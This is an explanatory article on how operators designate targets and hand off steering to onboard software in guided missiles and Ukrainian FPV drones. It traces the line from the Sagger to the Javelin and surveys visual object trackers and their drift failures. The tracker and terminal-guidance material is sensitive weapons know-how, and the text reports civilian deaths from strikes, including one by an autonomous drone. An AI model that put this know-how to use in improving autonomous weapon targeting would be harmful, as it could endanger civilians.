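# Target Designation and Lock-On Handoff in Guided Missiles and Drones

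## What happens when an operator locks a weapon onto a target

A guided weapon can change course after launch. In many guided weapons, a soldier marks a target in a video picture, and a processor aboard the weapon then steers towards it until the weapon strikes. Armies have had such missiles for decades, including the American Javelin anti-tank missile. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, small, cheap attack drones now have the same ability.

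Most of these are FPV ("first-person view") drones, small aircraft that carry explosives into their target and that a pilot flies using video from the drone's camera. They can reach about 35 kilometres behind the front line, according to Farrell (2026) in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways*. For most of the war, pilots steered them all the way to the target. Drones under full human control were still far more common than other drones at the end of 2025. But by August 2026, a considerable share of Ukraine's current drones had a target lock, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment and a former operator, whose account appeared in 24 Канал's Ukrainian news report *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026).

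### One attack, step by step

In 2025 a Ukrainian pilot, Lipa, and his navigator, Bober, attacked abandoned warehouses at the edge of Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes the attack in enough detail to analyze.

Before Lipa's attempt, a surveillance drone had picked up signs that a Russian drone team had moved into the warehouses, and another pilot had tried twice to hit the place with ordinary FPV drones. Russian jammers stopped both. Lipa made the third attempt with a drone that could finish the attack by itself. It is common to use one drone to search and another to strike. The regiment that Farrell visited pairs some of its strike drones with reconnaissance aircraft, which spot targets and relay the radio signal. During the search, people make every decision and can still change it by looking elsewhere,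 waiting or calling off the flight.

Recognition is the crew's judgement that the object on the screen is their intended target. From high over the village, one of the drone's cameras pointed at the eastern side of a particular building. Bober checked the picture, then a digital map, and agreed that they had found it. That judgement also depended heavily on the surveillance report, the map and knowledge of who held the village. The picture may be poor. The Cove's *Doctrine vs Reality*, an article on the Australian Army's professional website, describes FPV pilots deciding at speed and under stress from a flat, low-resolution image. A crew with doubts can still turn the drone away at this point, losing only battery charge.

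Designation is the operator's act of marking one object or point in the image as the thing to attack. The same New York Times reporter watched a test in western Ukraine in which a pilot named Janusz slid a square white cursor over the image of a moving black SUV. A close-up of the car opened in the corner of his screen, and he selected the lock. When he later swung the drone round and the cursor crossed the van he was sitting in, the software briefly offered him a lock on that too. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reports that the pilot can pick any object on the screen, whether a soldier, a bunker or an air-defence system. With a tool like this, only the operator knows which object is the right target.

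A lock is the state in which onboard software is following an image region and can steer the weapon towards it. The weapon does this with a seeker, which consists of a sensor in its nose and a processor; on a cheap drone, these are a camera and a very small computer. The tracker is the software that estimates, frame by frame, where the designated object is in the image. On Janusz's screen, the word "ENGAGE" appeared on a red banner and thin crosshairs settled on the middle of the car. TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way Into Ukraine's FPV Drones*, written in 2024 when the first footage appeared, explained that an autopilot that only keeps to its last heading after losing the signal may hit a stationary target, while a drone with a real lock could follow a moving one. Once the lock is on, the operator then also has to check whether the crosshairs are on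 the right object, and can still cancel.

At handoff, steering passes from the operator to the onboard software. Some systems combine designation, lock and handoff in a single step. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a Ukrainian company's demonstration in which flipping one switch drew a red square around a moving truck and handed over control. With such a system, the drone is already on its way by the time the operator can check the lock.

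At handoff, the operator gives up steering but may still be able to abort the attack. Janusz let his drone dive almost to the SUV's windscreen, took back control and banked away, then repeated the run. The news site WhoWhatWhy watched a similar test near Kyiv. The marker on the screen turned from green to red, the drone dived at an old Lada, and the operator aborted just before impact. One system in the CSIS report also lets the pilot adjust the flight path slightly during the final approach.

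All of this needs a working radio link. Lipa's drone lost its link during the descent and flew on, its software adjusting heading and speed. After that, neither man could abort or correct the attack. The unsupervised interval is the time between the operator's last chance to intervene and impact. At Borysivka it was some part of the dive. For a fire-and-forget missile, which needs no input from the operator after launch and commonly has no link to receive any, it is the entire flight. In the two tests the link held, so the interval was almost zero. A manufacturer's demonstration of an override may not reflect conditions at the front, because pilots there most need the software in the places where the override is most likely to fail.

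Nobody makes a decision at impact. The drone hit an exterior wall and exploded, and another drone filmed it. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt any Russian soldiers. Lipa concluded only that "they will change their location now."

Missiles are also described by when they lock on. With lock-on before launch, the seeker is already following the target when the gunner fires, so the gunner can check the lock first. With lock-on after launch, the seeker finds its target, or receives it, in flight. By that definition Lipa's drone locked on after launch, like other FPV drones with this equipment, but he was looking through its camera when it did. A gunner whose missile switches on its seeker beyond the next ridge has no such view. For human control, then, the moment of launch matters less than the last moment at which a person could both see what the weapon was following and intervene.

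### Why the pilot lets go

Jamming is the most obvious reason to hand guidance over to the drone. A jammer floods the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands and the drone's video, and armies put jammers beside the targets most worth attacking, such as command bunkers, artillery, air-defence systems and tanks. Portable Russian jammers have a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS, so the link tends to fail in the final approach, when a pilot steering by hand needs it most. If the pilot hands over before the drone enters that radius, the drone no longer depends on the link. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, has complained that Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukraine's own drones too.

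The link would often fail even without jamming. Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth block radio signals, and a drone drops behind them as it attacks. TWZ noted that video from FPV drones often breaks up or cuts out just before they hit. Distance makes the problem worse. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex said of a strike at 20 kilometres on what appeared to be a Russian tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." Satellite links avoid the hills, but according to Zhluktenko, the Starlink connection on the American-made Hornet drone can drop out during sharp manoeuvres or a steep dive.

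The pilot also works with a delay, seeing the target where it was a moment ago and sending corrections that take another moment to arrive. CSIS puts the delay at two to three seconds, which probably describes bad links, since pilots do hit moving vehicles by hand. With a delay that long, a truck at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres before the pilot's reaction can take effect. Software aboard the drone works from the picture directly, so it avoids the radio delay.

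The gunner of an older infantry anti-tank missile had to keep the sight on the target until impact, in view of the people under attack. A missile that follows the target by itself lets the gunner take cover right after launch. A drone pilot has less need of that protection, sitting kilometres away or in a control room on the other side of the country, but the handoff frees the pilot's attention. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics told reporters that autonomous functions also let one operator control more drones at once, which matters to a country with fewer soldiers than its enemy. Jamming takes the veto away from a pilot who might have used it, but an operator controlling several drones may fail to use it even with a good link, because they are looking at another drone.

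A drone can also resist jamming without a handoff by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which replaces the radio link and keeps the pilot in control to the end. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that such drones now make up 70 percent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

### Choosing, aiming, authorising and steering

When people say that a human "controls" a weapon, they may mean that the human chooses which object to attack, aims the weapon at that object or at a point on it, authorises the attack on behalf of a command that will answer for it, or steers the weapon to the target.

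Artillery has long divided these four tasks between different people. A forward observer identifies the target, checks it against the rules of engagement and calls for fire. The mortar crew then aims and fires the weapon without selecting the target. The Cove article describes a similar division in certain Ukrainian units, where the operator of a reconnaissance drone reports a target, a duty officer authorises the strike and a separate pilot carries it out. The article regards this as the right model, but the exception. Elsewhere, one soldier wearing goggles does all four tasks, sometimes within seconds, which makes it natural to think of them as a single act.

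Authorising an attack, choosing a target, aiming and steering are separate steps, and one can fail or be skipped while the others go ahead. The Cove describes pilots who could not find their assigned target, ran low on battery and dived on whatever else was in view, including civilians. Those pilots chose, aimed and steered, but nobody had authorised the attack. A drone can also hit the chosen target but miss the intended point on it. Operators told CSIS to expect a hit within a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably strike the tank, but perhaps not where the armour is thin.

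Terminal guidance, the automatic steering in the last part of the flight after the operator has designated a target, takes over only the steering. Ukraine's position, according to *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, is that a human must make any decision to strike. A drone like Lipa's is compatible with that. It also fits the American category of a semi-autonomous weapon, one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected; DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch munitions among the examples. (The definition dates from January 2023, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes an update as pending.)

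In some weapons, software rather than an operator now chooses the target. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a reported test in which ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets and struck without human involvement in the final decision. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays an account of a Russian drone with an autonomous targeting system that killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July.

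A human operator can still make a bad choice of target, and a lock at best ensures that the weapon hits what the operator chose. The Cove cites United Nations monitors who found that FPV pilots, with live video of what they were about to hit, had struck people on bicycles, in buses and in ambulances.

### An object in the world and a pattern in an image

A lock may not follow the target the operator has in mind. Lipa and Bober were after a Russian drone team that they believed was inside a certain building, so they attacked the building, and their drone's sensors and software tracked its image. The software had no information about the team. If the Russians had left by a far door while the drone was descending, the wall would have looked the same and the drone would still have flown into it.

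Even when the target is a vehicle the operator can see on the screen, the tracker follows only its appearance from one frame to the next. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes guidance modules, told The Kyiv Independent that his newer software can recognise a target as it passes through shadow or behind trees, where a lock on "a set of pixels" would lose it. The newer software still relies on appearance, which can mislead. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned aside at the last minute and struck a pile of debris.

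The operator judges that an object is a tank, that it belongs to the enemy, and that nobody beside it should be spared. The software does not make these judgements and only follows a pattern in an image. At the moment of designation, that pattern matches the object the operator judged, because the operator has just put the cursor on it. Some of the operator's judgement may no longer hold when the weapon arrives.

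## Guidance from wire-steered missiles to fire-and-forget seekers

The gunner of an early anti-tank missile steered it by hand until it hit the tank or missed, which was much more work than a drone pilot has after locking onto a target. With later weapons, the gunner only had to keep a sight or laser beam on the target, and a Javelin gunner has nothing to do after launch. In every case, a person or device must track the target during the flight. While a person does the tracking, they can still redirect the missile.

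### Steering by joystick

The Soviet Malyutka, which NATO called the Sagger, trailed a thin wire. The gunner watched the missile and the tank at the same time and steered with a joystick that sent commands down the wire. The US Army's training command, TRADOC, examined the weapon after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, and its bulletin *Soviet ATGM's* (1975) gives a flight time of 27 seconds at the maximum range of 3,000 metres. Western armies had similar missiles, including the French-made ENTAC, the subject of a 1960s US Army manual for instructors, *FM 23-6*.

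Steering this way took a lot of practice. Sagger gunners reportedly fired 2,300 simulated shots to qualify and another 50 to 60 every week to maintain their skill. During the 1973 war, the Egyptian army drove simulators in vans to just behind the front line so that its gunners could keep practising every day.

The gunner steered the Sagger by hand, and every movement of his hand affected its flight. If he flinched, the missile swerved, and if he then overcorrected, he could lose control of it. If he died, the commands stopped, and the missile could not find the tank on its own. He could call off the attack at any point before impact by steering the missile into empty ground, although it responded slowly and a correction in the last seconds might come too late.

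The operator also failed often. In American tests, the first shot at 1,500 metres had a 61 percent chance of destroying a stationary tank in full view, and a 31 percent chance when the tank's hull was behind cover. These figures are for kills, so some of the failures may have been hits that did too little damage. The tests took place under ideal conditions, and TRADOC cited foreign reports that the missile did considerably worse in combat.

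TRADOC looked for a weakness in the weapon's main parts. It considered the guidance system immune to electronic interference, and nobody had found a practical way to counter the warhead. The bulletin called the gunner the most vulnerable component, and its advice to American tank units was all about defeating him. Because he had to steer the missile with a joystick until impact, he was worth shooting at throughout its flight.

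### Keeping a sight on the target

The American TOW (tube-launched, optically tracked, wire-guided) missile relieved the gunner of half that work. The gunner puts the crosshairs on the target, fires, and keeps them there. A beacon in the missile's tail shines back at the launcher, which calculates how far the missile has strayed from the gunner's line of sight and sends corrections down the wire. According to *FM 3-22.34*, the U.S. Army's 2003 manual for the weapon, this process continues until the missile hits, at a range of up to 3,750 metres. The gunner does not have to allow for wind or the target's movement.

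The gunner still has to follow the target, because the missile goes where the crosshairs point. A gunner who flinches moves the crosshairs but can bring them back. If the gunner dies, the launcher keeps guiding the missile towards whatever the sight is left pointing at. A gunner who recognises a friendly vehicle can steer the missile away by swinging the sight towards open ground. As with the Sagger, this is possible until just before impact, but doing it reliably no longer takes thousands of practice shots.

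Newer TOW missiles use a radio link instead of a wire. The change makes no difference to gunners, according to *Military.com*'s short video page *TOW Wireless Missile in Action*. They have to keep doing the same task during the attack with either link.

The TOW 2B version of the missile flies 2.25 metres above the gunner's line of sight and automatically fires its warhead downwards when a sensor detects the shape and magnetic field of a vehicle beneath it. The gunner chooses the target and tracks it throughout the flight, but the shape and magnetic field do not establish that the vehicle beneath the missile is the one in the gunner's crosshairs.

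### Holding a laser on the target

The Hellfire, an American missile carried by helicopters and drones, has a seeker that detects laser light. Somebody holds an invisible laser beam on the target, and the missile steers towards the reflection. The U.S. Air Force's *AGM-114* (2022) calls this "semi-active" laser guidance, since the missile has a sensor but the light comes from the aircraft that fired, another aircraft or soldiers on the ground.

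A drone pilot can designate a target on screen in a moment, but laser designation must continue until impact because the spot exists only while someone keeps the laser on the target. It therefore matters little whether a Hellfire locks on before or after launch, since someone is still holding the spot when the missile arrives. According to *TM 1-1520-238-10*, the operator's manual for the Apache helicopter, the two modes differ only in when the crew switches on the laser.

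If the operator's hand is unsteady, the laser spot moves and the missile follows it. If the beam goes out because the operator has died or lost sight of the target, the missile keeps flying. According to U.S. Department of Defense doctrine on laser designation, it continues unguided in the direction of release and may put friendly troops along that path in more danger than before. Switching off the laser is therefore a poor way to cancel an attack. If the first operator can no longer see a moving target, a second can take over. An operator can also move the spot slowly to something else nearby without interrupting the beam.

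Crews can abort an attack by moving the laser spot. Thompson's *Cleared hot*, a US Air Force article about drone crews, describes a sensor operator holding the crosshairs on the target through the countdown to impact. If the situation changes, the controller who cleared the strike gives the order to abort, and the sensor operator moves the laser to a place where the explosion should harm nobody. Aircrews call this "shift cold", according to an article in Just Security.

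The crew has little time to divert a missile in flight. Just Security gives flight times from under 30 seconds to more than a minute for laser-guided weapons, depending on the weapon, the aircraft's height and its distance from the target. A longer flight gives civilians more time to walk into the area, but also gives the crew more time to notice them and react. The crew needs a clear live picture and somewhere safe to send the missile, and someone with enough authority and knowledge has to make the decision. The missile then needs time to turn, so the crew has to make any correction some seconds before impact. Under American doctrine, the manoeuvre is a last resort, and planners should not present it to commanders as a way of reducing civilian harm.

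The option to move the laser after launch may be of little use, because somebody must notice the mistake and tell the crew in time. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, the US military fired a Hellfire at a Toyota Corolla that it believed was about to attack American troops at the airport. Three unnamed sources cited in Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand's *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* said that the CIA sent an urgent warning just after launch that civilians were probably in the area and children might be in the car. Seconds later the missile hit the car, as guided, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general found a series of errors, including a failure to notice a child just before the strike, but no criminal negligence, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021).

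An enemy with a laser detector may also be able to trace a laser beam to its source, so under the doctrine, operators should keep the beam on only as long as the weapon needs it. With a Hellfire, they can wait until after launch to switch it on. This reduces their exposure but also shortens the time the missile is guided, and the missile may miss if they wait too long.

### The search for a missile that needs no gunner

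American infantry in the 1970s and 1980s carried the Dragon, a smaller wire-guided missile that worked much like TOW. It was inaccurate and had a range of only about 1,000 metres. The gunner had to stay in the open with the sight on the target tank for up to 11 seconds, within range of its guns. The Army began work on a replacement in 1979 but gave up within months because the prototype was too heavy.

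A better idea came out of sensor research the same year. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was getting good results from a new kind of infrared detector that forms images from heat, and James Tegnelia, the project's manager, asked for ways to use it. According to Big Think, a consulting contractor suggested a fire-and-forget missile to replace TOW and Dragon because their gunners were so exposed to return fire after launch.

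DARPA's Tank Breaker programme set out to build the seeker for a fire-and-forget anti-tank missile. The missile was to weigh less than 35 pounds (16 kilograms), reach 2,000 metres and strike a tank from above, where its armour is thinnest.

In 1986 the Army paid for three competing designs. Texas Instruments offered a thermal-imaging seeker that grew out of Tank Breaker, Hughes offered guidance over an optical fibre, and Ford Aerospace offered a missile that would ride a laser beam to the target. A beam-rider needs somebody to hold the beam in place, and a fibre can keep the gunner connected to the missile until it hits. The Army chose the Texas Instruments design, which did not need the gunner after launch. DARPA's *Tank Breaker/Javelin* dates the shoot-off to 1987 and 1988 and the approval for full-scale development to 1989.

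Problems with making the seeker then nearly ended the programme. In the early 1990s, no more than 2 percent of the detectors Texas Instruments made for the missile met the full standard. The programme survived by switching to a Hughes design that was easier to manufacture. The first American units received their Javelins in June 1996, according to Think Defence's *Javelin ATGW*, and British forces had them from 2005. In its brochure *Javelin*, Lockheed Martin, one of the two makers, puts production so far at more than 50,000 missiles and expects the US military to keep the weapon until 2050.

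Soldiers have also used the Javelin against targets other than tanks. British government figures given to parliament and reproduced by Think Defence total nearly 600 Javelins fired in Afghanistan in the year to November 2009, where targets were commonly unarmoured. Judging whether the people in a compound are fighters is much harder than recognising a tank through a thermal sight, and the image alone may not be enough to tell.

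### A Javelin's flight

The gunner searches through the sight on the launcher, switches to the view from the missile's own seeker, marks the target there and locks on. *FGM-148 Javelin*, a technical description on the website GlobalSecurity.org, notes that a gunner who is uneasy about the picture can go back to the other views without firing. The gunner can do this until pulling the second trigger, which fires the missile.

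The launcher has a sharper thermal sight than the missile because the gunner needs to tell enemy vehicles from friendly ones. The original missile's detector had 64 by 64 elements, which was enough because the missile only had to track an object that the gunner had already recognised.

A small motor pushes the missile out of the tube, and the main motor ignites once it is a safe distance away. Against a tank, the missile normally climbs to about 150 metres and then dives onto the roof. For buildings or targets under cover, the gunner can choose a flatter path that peaks at about 60 metres.

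The seeker's view of the target changes during flight. At launch it shows the front or side of a distant tank from ground level. During the dive it shows the tank's roof from above, growing until it fills the picture, and the tank may have turned since launch. The tracker has to treat all of these images as the same object. In the last phase it also picks the exact point to hit, which a TOW gunner does with the crosshairs.

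The gunner and the missile do not communicate during the flight, so the missile's course is unaffected if the gunner flinches or dies after launch, and a gunner who has second thoughts cannot call it off. Think Defence writes that the gunner can control the missile in flight, but this conflicts with the makers' description of a weapon that guides itself "without external commands". The original missile could fly for about 19 seconds, in which time a car at 40 kilometres an hour covers some 210 metres. A car could therefore pull up beside the tank after launch, when no one could stop the missile.

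### The current upgrade

The US Army is now replacing both the Javelin missile and its launch unit. *Javelin Antitank Missile System*, part of the fiscal year 2025 report from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), describes slow progress on the missile. The new G-model, which has a different seeker and guidance electronics, failed a flight test in fiscal year 2022, and engineers were still analysing the failure when the report came out. Development and testing will take another four years, and production will begin only after the missile passes a series of government-supervised flights.

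The lightweight launch unit is further along. DOT&E expected soldiers to start receiving it between January and March 2026, one quarter later than it had forecast in its previous report. Engineers had traced a software fault and written two updates to deal with it, but soldiers had not yet helped test them. DOT&E wanted them to do so before any unit got the equipment. Breaking Defense (2026) reported the first deliveries to the Army in May.

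The launch unit matters more for human control than the missile does. A Javelin gunner makes every judgement before launch, so a better sight improves them all. Raytheon, the other maker, says that the new unit doubles the old one's ability to detect and recognise targets. But better sights also encourage longer shots. The Pentagon gives the Javelin's range as 2,500 metres, while Barton's *UK used Block 1E Javelin missile in record 4 km hit* reports that British soldiers with the new unit hit a target at 4 kilometres in May 2025. The test office still wants the Army to demonstrate the upgraded weapon's maximum effective range. At 4 kilometres, the target is smaller in the seeker's picture at launch, and the missile flies for longer with nobody able to interrupt it.

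### What gunners gained and gave up

From the first of these weapons to the last, the gunner became safer and the last human decision moved earlier, though not necessarily at every step. A Sagger gunner might have to keep watching for 27 seconds under fire, and could redirect the missile throughout. A Javelin gunner can take cover as soon as he fires but can no longer redirect the missile.

The weapons in between fit the pattern less well. With TOW, the last correction still came just before impact. TOW was not obviously safer, since its gunner sits at the launcher, while a Sagger gunner could hide up to 80 metres from a vehicle carrying the missiles. Its main benefit was that ordinary soldiers could hit targets with it. Laser guidance lets the crew that fired a Hellfire turn away if someone else holds the beam on the target, and the last correction comes only a few seconds earlier than with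 TOW. Most of the loss of late corrections came in one step, with the Javelin.

The Javelin automated target tracking, which TOW and Hellfire leave to a person. TOW's electronics follow the missile, and a Hellfire's seeker follows a laser spot that a person holds on the target. With either weapon, a person keeps watching the target and can decide from second to second whether it is still the right one. The Javelin's tracker can follow the target but cannot determine whether the attack should continue.

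So making a weapon more automatic does not always reduce the operator's control. The Sagger was the least automatic of the four, and its gunner had the most influence over the missile in flight. Yet even in good conditions he failed to destroy a partly hidden tank about two times in three, and a missile that missed came down somewhere he had not chosen. Control can mean that the weapon does what the operator wanted at the moment of firing, or that the operator can change his mind while the missile is in flight. TOW greatly improved the first kind of control and kept the second. Javelin also improved on the Sagger in the first sense, but its gunner cannot redirect the missile after launch.

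A gunner who steers a missile by hand can reconsider the attack during flight, but this is hard to do while guiding the missile and being harassed by the enemy. A Javelin gunner has up to four minutes before the seeker's coolant runs out, can use some of that time to examine the target more closely, and may decide better because he doesn't have to fly the missile. But checking the target before launch can't reveal a car that arrives afterward. That may hardly ever matter in a tank battle on open ground, where the flight lasts ten or fifteen seconds, but it easily could in a town, with a missile that flies for a minute.

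FPV drones with terminal guidance reduce the old trade-off between keeping the gunner safe and allowing late corrections, because a distant pilot can designate the target late in the flight. If the radio link then fails, the drone's software has to keep tracking the right object without the pilot's help, as a Javelin does after launch.

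## How onboard software follows a chosen target

After a drone loses its radio link, its tracker can use only the data it stored when the pilot designated the target and new images from the camera. How well it follows that target for the rest of the flight depends on what the stored data contains and how the software compares it with each image.

Weapon makers publish little about their trackers, but computer-vision researchers have worked publicly on the same problem for decades, for uses such as video editing and sports analysis. Usually, someone draws a box around an object in the first frame of a video, and the software has to find that object in every later frame. *Fully-Convolutional Siamese Networks for Object Tracking* (Bertinetto, Valmadre and colleagues, 2016) describes the object as "identified solely by a rectangle". The rectangle could contain anything, so nobody can train the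 software beforehand to recognise that particular object. A pilot who puts a cursor on a car gives the software much the same task.

### Matching a stored patch

The simplest trackers keep the patch of image inside the box, called the template, and slide it over the next frame. The method goes back to an algorithm that Lucas and Kanade published in 1981. At each position the tracker calculates a similarity score:

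S(p) = Σ T(x) · I(x + p)

T(x) is the brightness of the template at pixel x. I(x + p) is the brightness of the new frame's pixel beneath it when the template is shifted by p, and Σ means summing the products over all the template's pixels. Brightness is measured relative to the average, so pixels darker than average have negative values.

Suppose the template is a row of three pixels, dark, bright and dark, with the values −1, 2 and −1. The template scores 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 when it lies over the same pattern in the next frame. It scores 0 − 2 − 2 = −4 when it is one pixel to the side, if the background around the pattern has the value 0. The tracker takes the highest-scoring position as the target's new one and starts the next search there.

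A raw patch often scores well on parts of the background too. *Visual Object Tracking using Adaptive Correlation Filters* (Bolme, Beveridge and colleagues, 2010) replaced the patch, T in the formula, with a grid of weights called a filter. Its method, MOSSE (minimum output sum of squared error), starts from an ideal score map with one narrow peak at the target's centre and values near zero elsewhere. It then calculates the weights that bring the real score map as close as possible to the ideal one. The tracker handled 669 frames per second on an ordinary desktop processor of the time, while cameras produced 25 to 30. This speed is still useful where computing power is limited, and *Benchmarking Online Object Trackers for Underwater Robot Position Locking Applications* (2025) included MOSSE among its candidates.

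The shape of the peak also gives the software a way to estimate whether it still has the target. Bolme and colleagues used the peak-to-sidelobe ratio:

PSR = (peak score − average of the other scores) / standard deviation of the other scores

The "other scores" exclude a small area around the peak. If they average 0.05 and typically vary by 0.02, a peak of 0.85 gives a ratio of 40, and a peak of 0.19 gives a ratio of 7. In the researchers' experience, the ratio was between 20 and 60 in normal tracking and dropped to about 7 when something hid the object or the tracker had lost it. The software could then pause, and resume if the object reappeared looking much the same. With a raw patch, the ratio stayed between 3 and 10 and was not useful for judging track quality.

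The ratio measures how far one place in the image stands out from the rest. That place is usually the target, but *Correlation Tracking via Robust Region Proposals* (2018) shows a case where something else scored higher. If a marked truck drives behind a barn while a similar truck remains in view, the second truck could produce a tall, clean peak. A high ratio is therefore good evidence that the tracker has found something resembling its template, but weaker evidence that it has found the same object.

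### Comparing learned features

A tracker like MOSSE learns about its target only from the video it is tracking, which may provide just a few seconds of footage. SiamFC, a tracker developed by Bertinetto and colleagues, does most of its learning beforehand. It uses a neural network that converts an image into features, numbers that describe patterns in each part of the image. The researchers trained the network on pairs of frames showing the same object at different moments in a video. Positions on the object counted as matches, and positions away from it counted as mismatches. Training on more than 4,400 videos favoured features that stay similar when an object turns or the light changes.

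The score looks much like the earlier one:

f(z, x) = φ(z) ∗ φ(x) + b

Here z is the picture of the object from the first frame, x is the area to search in the new frame, φ is the network and b is a constant. The symbol ∗ stands for the same sliding comparison as before, applied to features instead of brightness.

SiamFC's training videos showed 30 kinds of animals and vehicles, but the training did not use these categories. SiamFC can give a high score to the same car seen from a slightly different angle without having a category for cars. Like the older trackers, it measures resemblance, but it is much better at disregarding unimportant differences.

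SiamFC also relies on the target's last position. It searches an area about four times the target's previous size and gives lower scores to positions far from the last one. This rules out a similar car on the other side of the picture but helps less with one parked alongside. It can also leave the tracker searching in the wrong place after the target has been out of sight for a while. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič, 2025) gives both weaknesses as reasons researchers moved on from this family of trackers, which had trouble telling targets from similar surroundings and, because of its local search, coped badly with targets that disappeared completely.

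### Trackers with a memory

Many of the best recent trackers build on segmentation models, which trace an object's outline instead of drawing a box around it. *SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Meta released for video. The user clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and the model outlines it and follows it through the video. In ordinary tracking, the model keeps the first frame, with the outline the user approved, and the six most recent frames, with outlines it produced itself. It compares each new frame's features with this memory before producing the next outline. A separate output estimates whether the object is visible.

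A single click can be ambiguous. Ravi and colleagues trained SAM 2 on parts as well as whole objects, so a click on a person's hat could mean the hat or the person. The model proposes several outlines and estimates the accuracy of each. Unless the user clicks again, it tracks the outline with the highest estimate. If a weapon used a tracker like this, a pilot who clicked once on the top of a tank might mean the tank, the turret or a soldier standing in the hatch, and the software would choose which to follow. The choice might make little difference to hitting the tank, but it would matter more if the soldier climbed out and ran, because the tracker could follow the soldier instead of the tank.

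One weakness of SAM 2 is that it stores every new frame in its memory, even when the outline is wrong or the object is out of sight. Alansari, Naseer and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Memory Design in SAM-Based Visual Object Tracking*, report that its successor, SAM 3, keeps only frames in which it confidently detects the target. They find this an improvement, but still inadequate when the target disappears for a long time or the scene is cluttered.

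Videnović and colleagues set aside part of SAM 2's memory for frames that help tell the target from similar objects. They noticed that shortly before SAM 2 switched to a similar object, one of its rejected outlines often already covered that object. Their version, DAM4SAM, saves a frame when a rejected outline disagrees with the chosen one in this way and the tracking looks reliable. The saved frame shows both the target and the look-alike, with the look-alike marked as background. On 180 videos full of similar objects, the share of frames tracked successfully rose from 88.7 to 94.4 percent.

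The trackers behind these results ran on powerful graphics processors, while a cheap attack drone carries a far smaller computer. The Kyiv Independent describes the targeting software on Ukraine's FPV drones as mostly fairly simple and compares it to the focus tracking on a decent camera. Trackers used at the front may therefore have both the older weaknesses and those that remain in the best research systems.

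### Whether to update the template

Any tracker needs a policy on updating its template, because a tracker with a fixed template can lose an object whose appearance changes. In an attack, the target's appearance changes as the drone approaches. According to Latent Space's *The Autonomous Drone Tech Stack & Economics of Drones*, an interview with Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of the Ukrainian guidance company The Fourth Law, pilots using the company's first product locked on from a few hundred metres away. A truck marked at 400 metres appears eight times as wide at 50 metres. Trackers can compensate for size by comparing the template at several scales, but the closer view also shows wheels, windows and markings that were blurred at designation. If the truck turns, the drone may see a side that isn't in the template.

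Updating the template solves this problem but can also add background to the template. MOSSE blends each new view of the target into its filter and gives recent frames more weight. In one test video, the filter was following a point in the middle of a man's face. When he turned, that point moved towards the edge of his head, and background filled much of the tracking window. The filter adapted to this mix of head and background. When a target turned back after such a movement, the tracker sometimes settled on a new spot or followed the background instead. Researchers use the term "track drift" for the gradual slide of the tracked region off the designated object.

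The peak-to-sidelobe ratio was low during these episodes, which indicated a problem but gave the software no correct picture of the target. Restoring the original template does not always work, since the target may no longer look like it by then.

Matthews, Ishikawa and Baker (2004), in *The Template Update Problem*, wrote that researchers had paid very little attention to how a tracker should update its picture of the target, and proposed a method that avoided the drift of the simplest approach. The problem still limits the best trackers twenty-two years later. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Track from Privileged Target Appearances*, measured its effect by giving a tracker a perfect picture of the target, cut from the same frame it was searching. This is impossible in real use because it requires already knowing where the target is. On LaSOT, a standard collection of long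 videos, the tracker's score (roughly the average overlap between its box and the correct one) rose from 73.0 to 88.2 percent. A large part of the remaining error therefore comes from not having a picture of the target that is both accurate and up to date.

The first template is accurate because a person drew the box. Every later one comes from the tracker's own estimate of where the target is, and Chen and colleagues point out that an update rule cannot check that estimate against the truth. While the video link works, a pilot can see that the crosshairs have slipped onto a hedge and mark the truck again. Once the link fails, the tracker can compare its latest picture only with earlier ones, some of which may already be wrong.

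Researchers have found ways to make bad updates less likely. *Drift-Resilient Temporal Priors for Visual Tracking* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that scores each recent frame for reliability and gives doubtful frames less influence, while the first template always keeps full weight. The best version reached 77.5 percent on the LaSOT benchmark. *Segment Anything with Motion, Geometry, and Semantic Adaptation* (2026) presents a tracker that freezes its stored description of the target when the target's apparent shape or content changes suspiciously, then tries to recover.

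What a tracker stores can matter as much as how much it can store. When Videnović and colleagues stopped SAM 2 from storing frames without a visible target, it tracked successfully in 90.3 percent of frames instead of 88.7. In another experiment, they saved frames containing look-alikes without first checking that the tracking was reliable. The outlines became less accurate, probably because the memory then included the tracker's mistakes.

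Giving the first template permanent weight helps preserve the operator's choice to some extent. But in these benchmarks someone drew the first box carefully, with plenty of time, whereas a drone pilot may have a grainy picture and only a second or two. If the pilot's box includes the edge of a car and much of the wall behind it, the wall gets the same permanent weight as the car.

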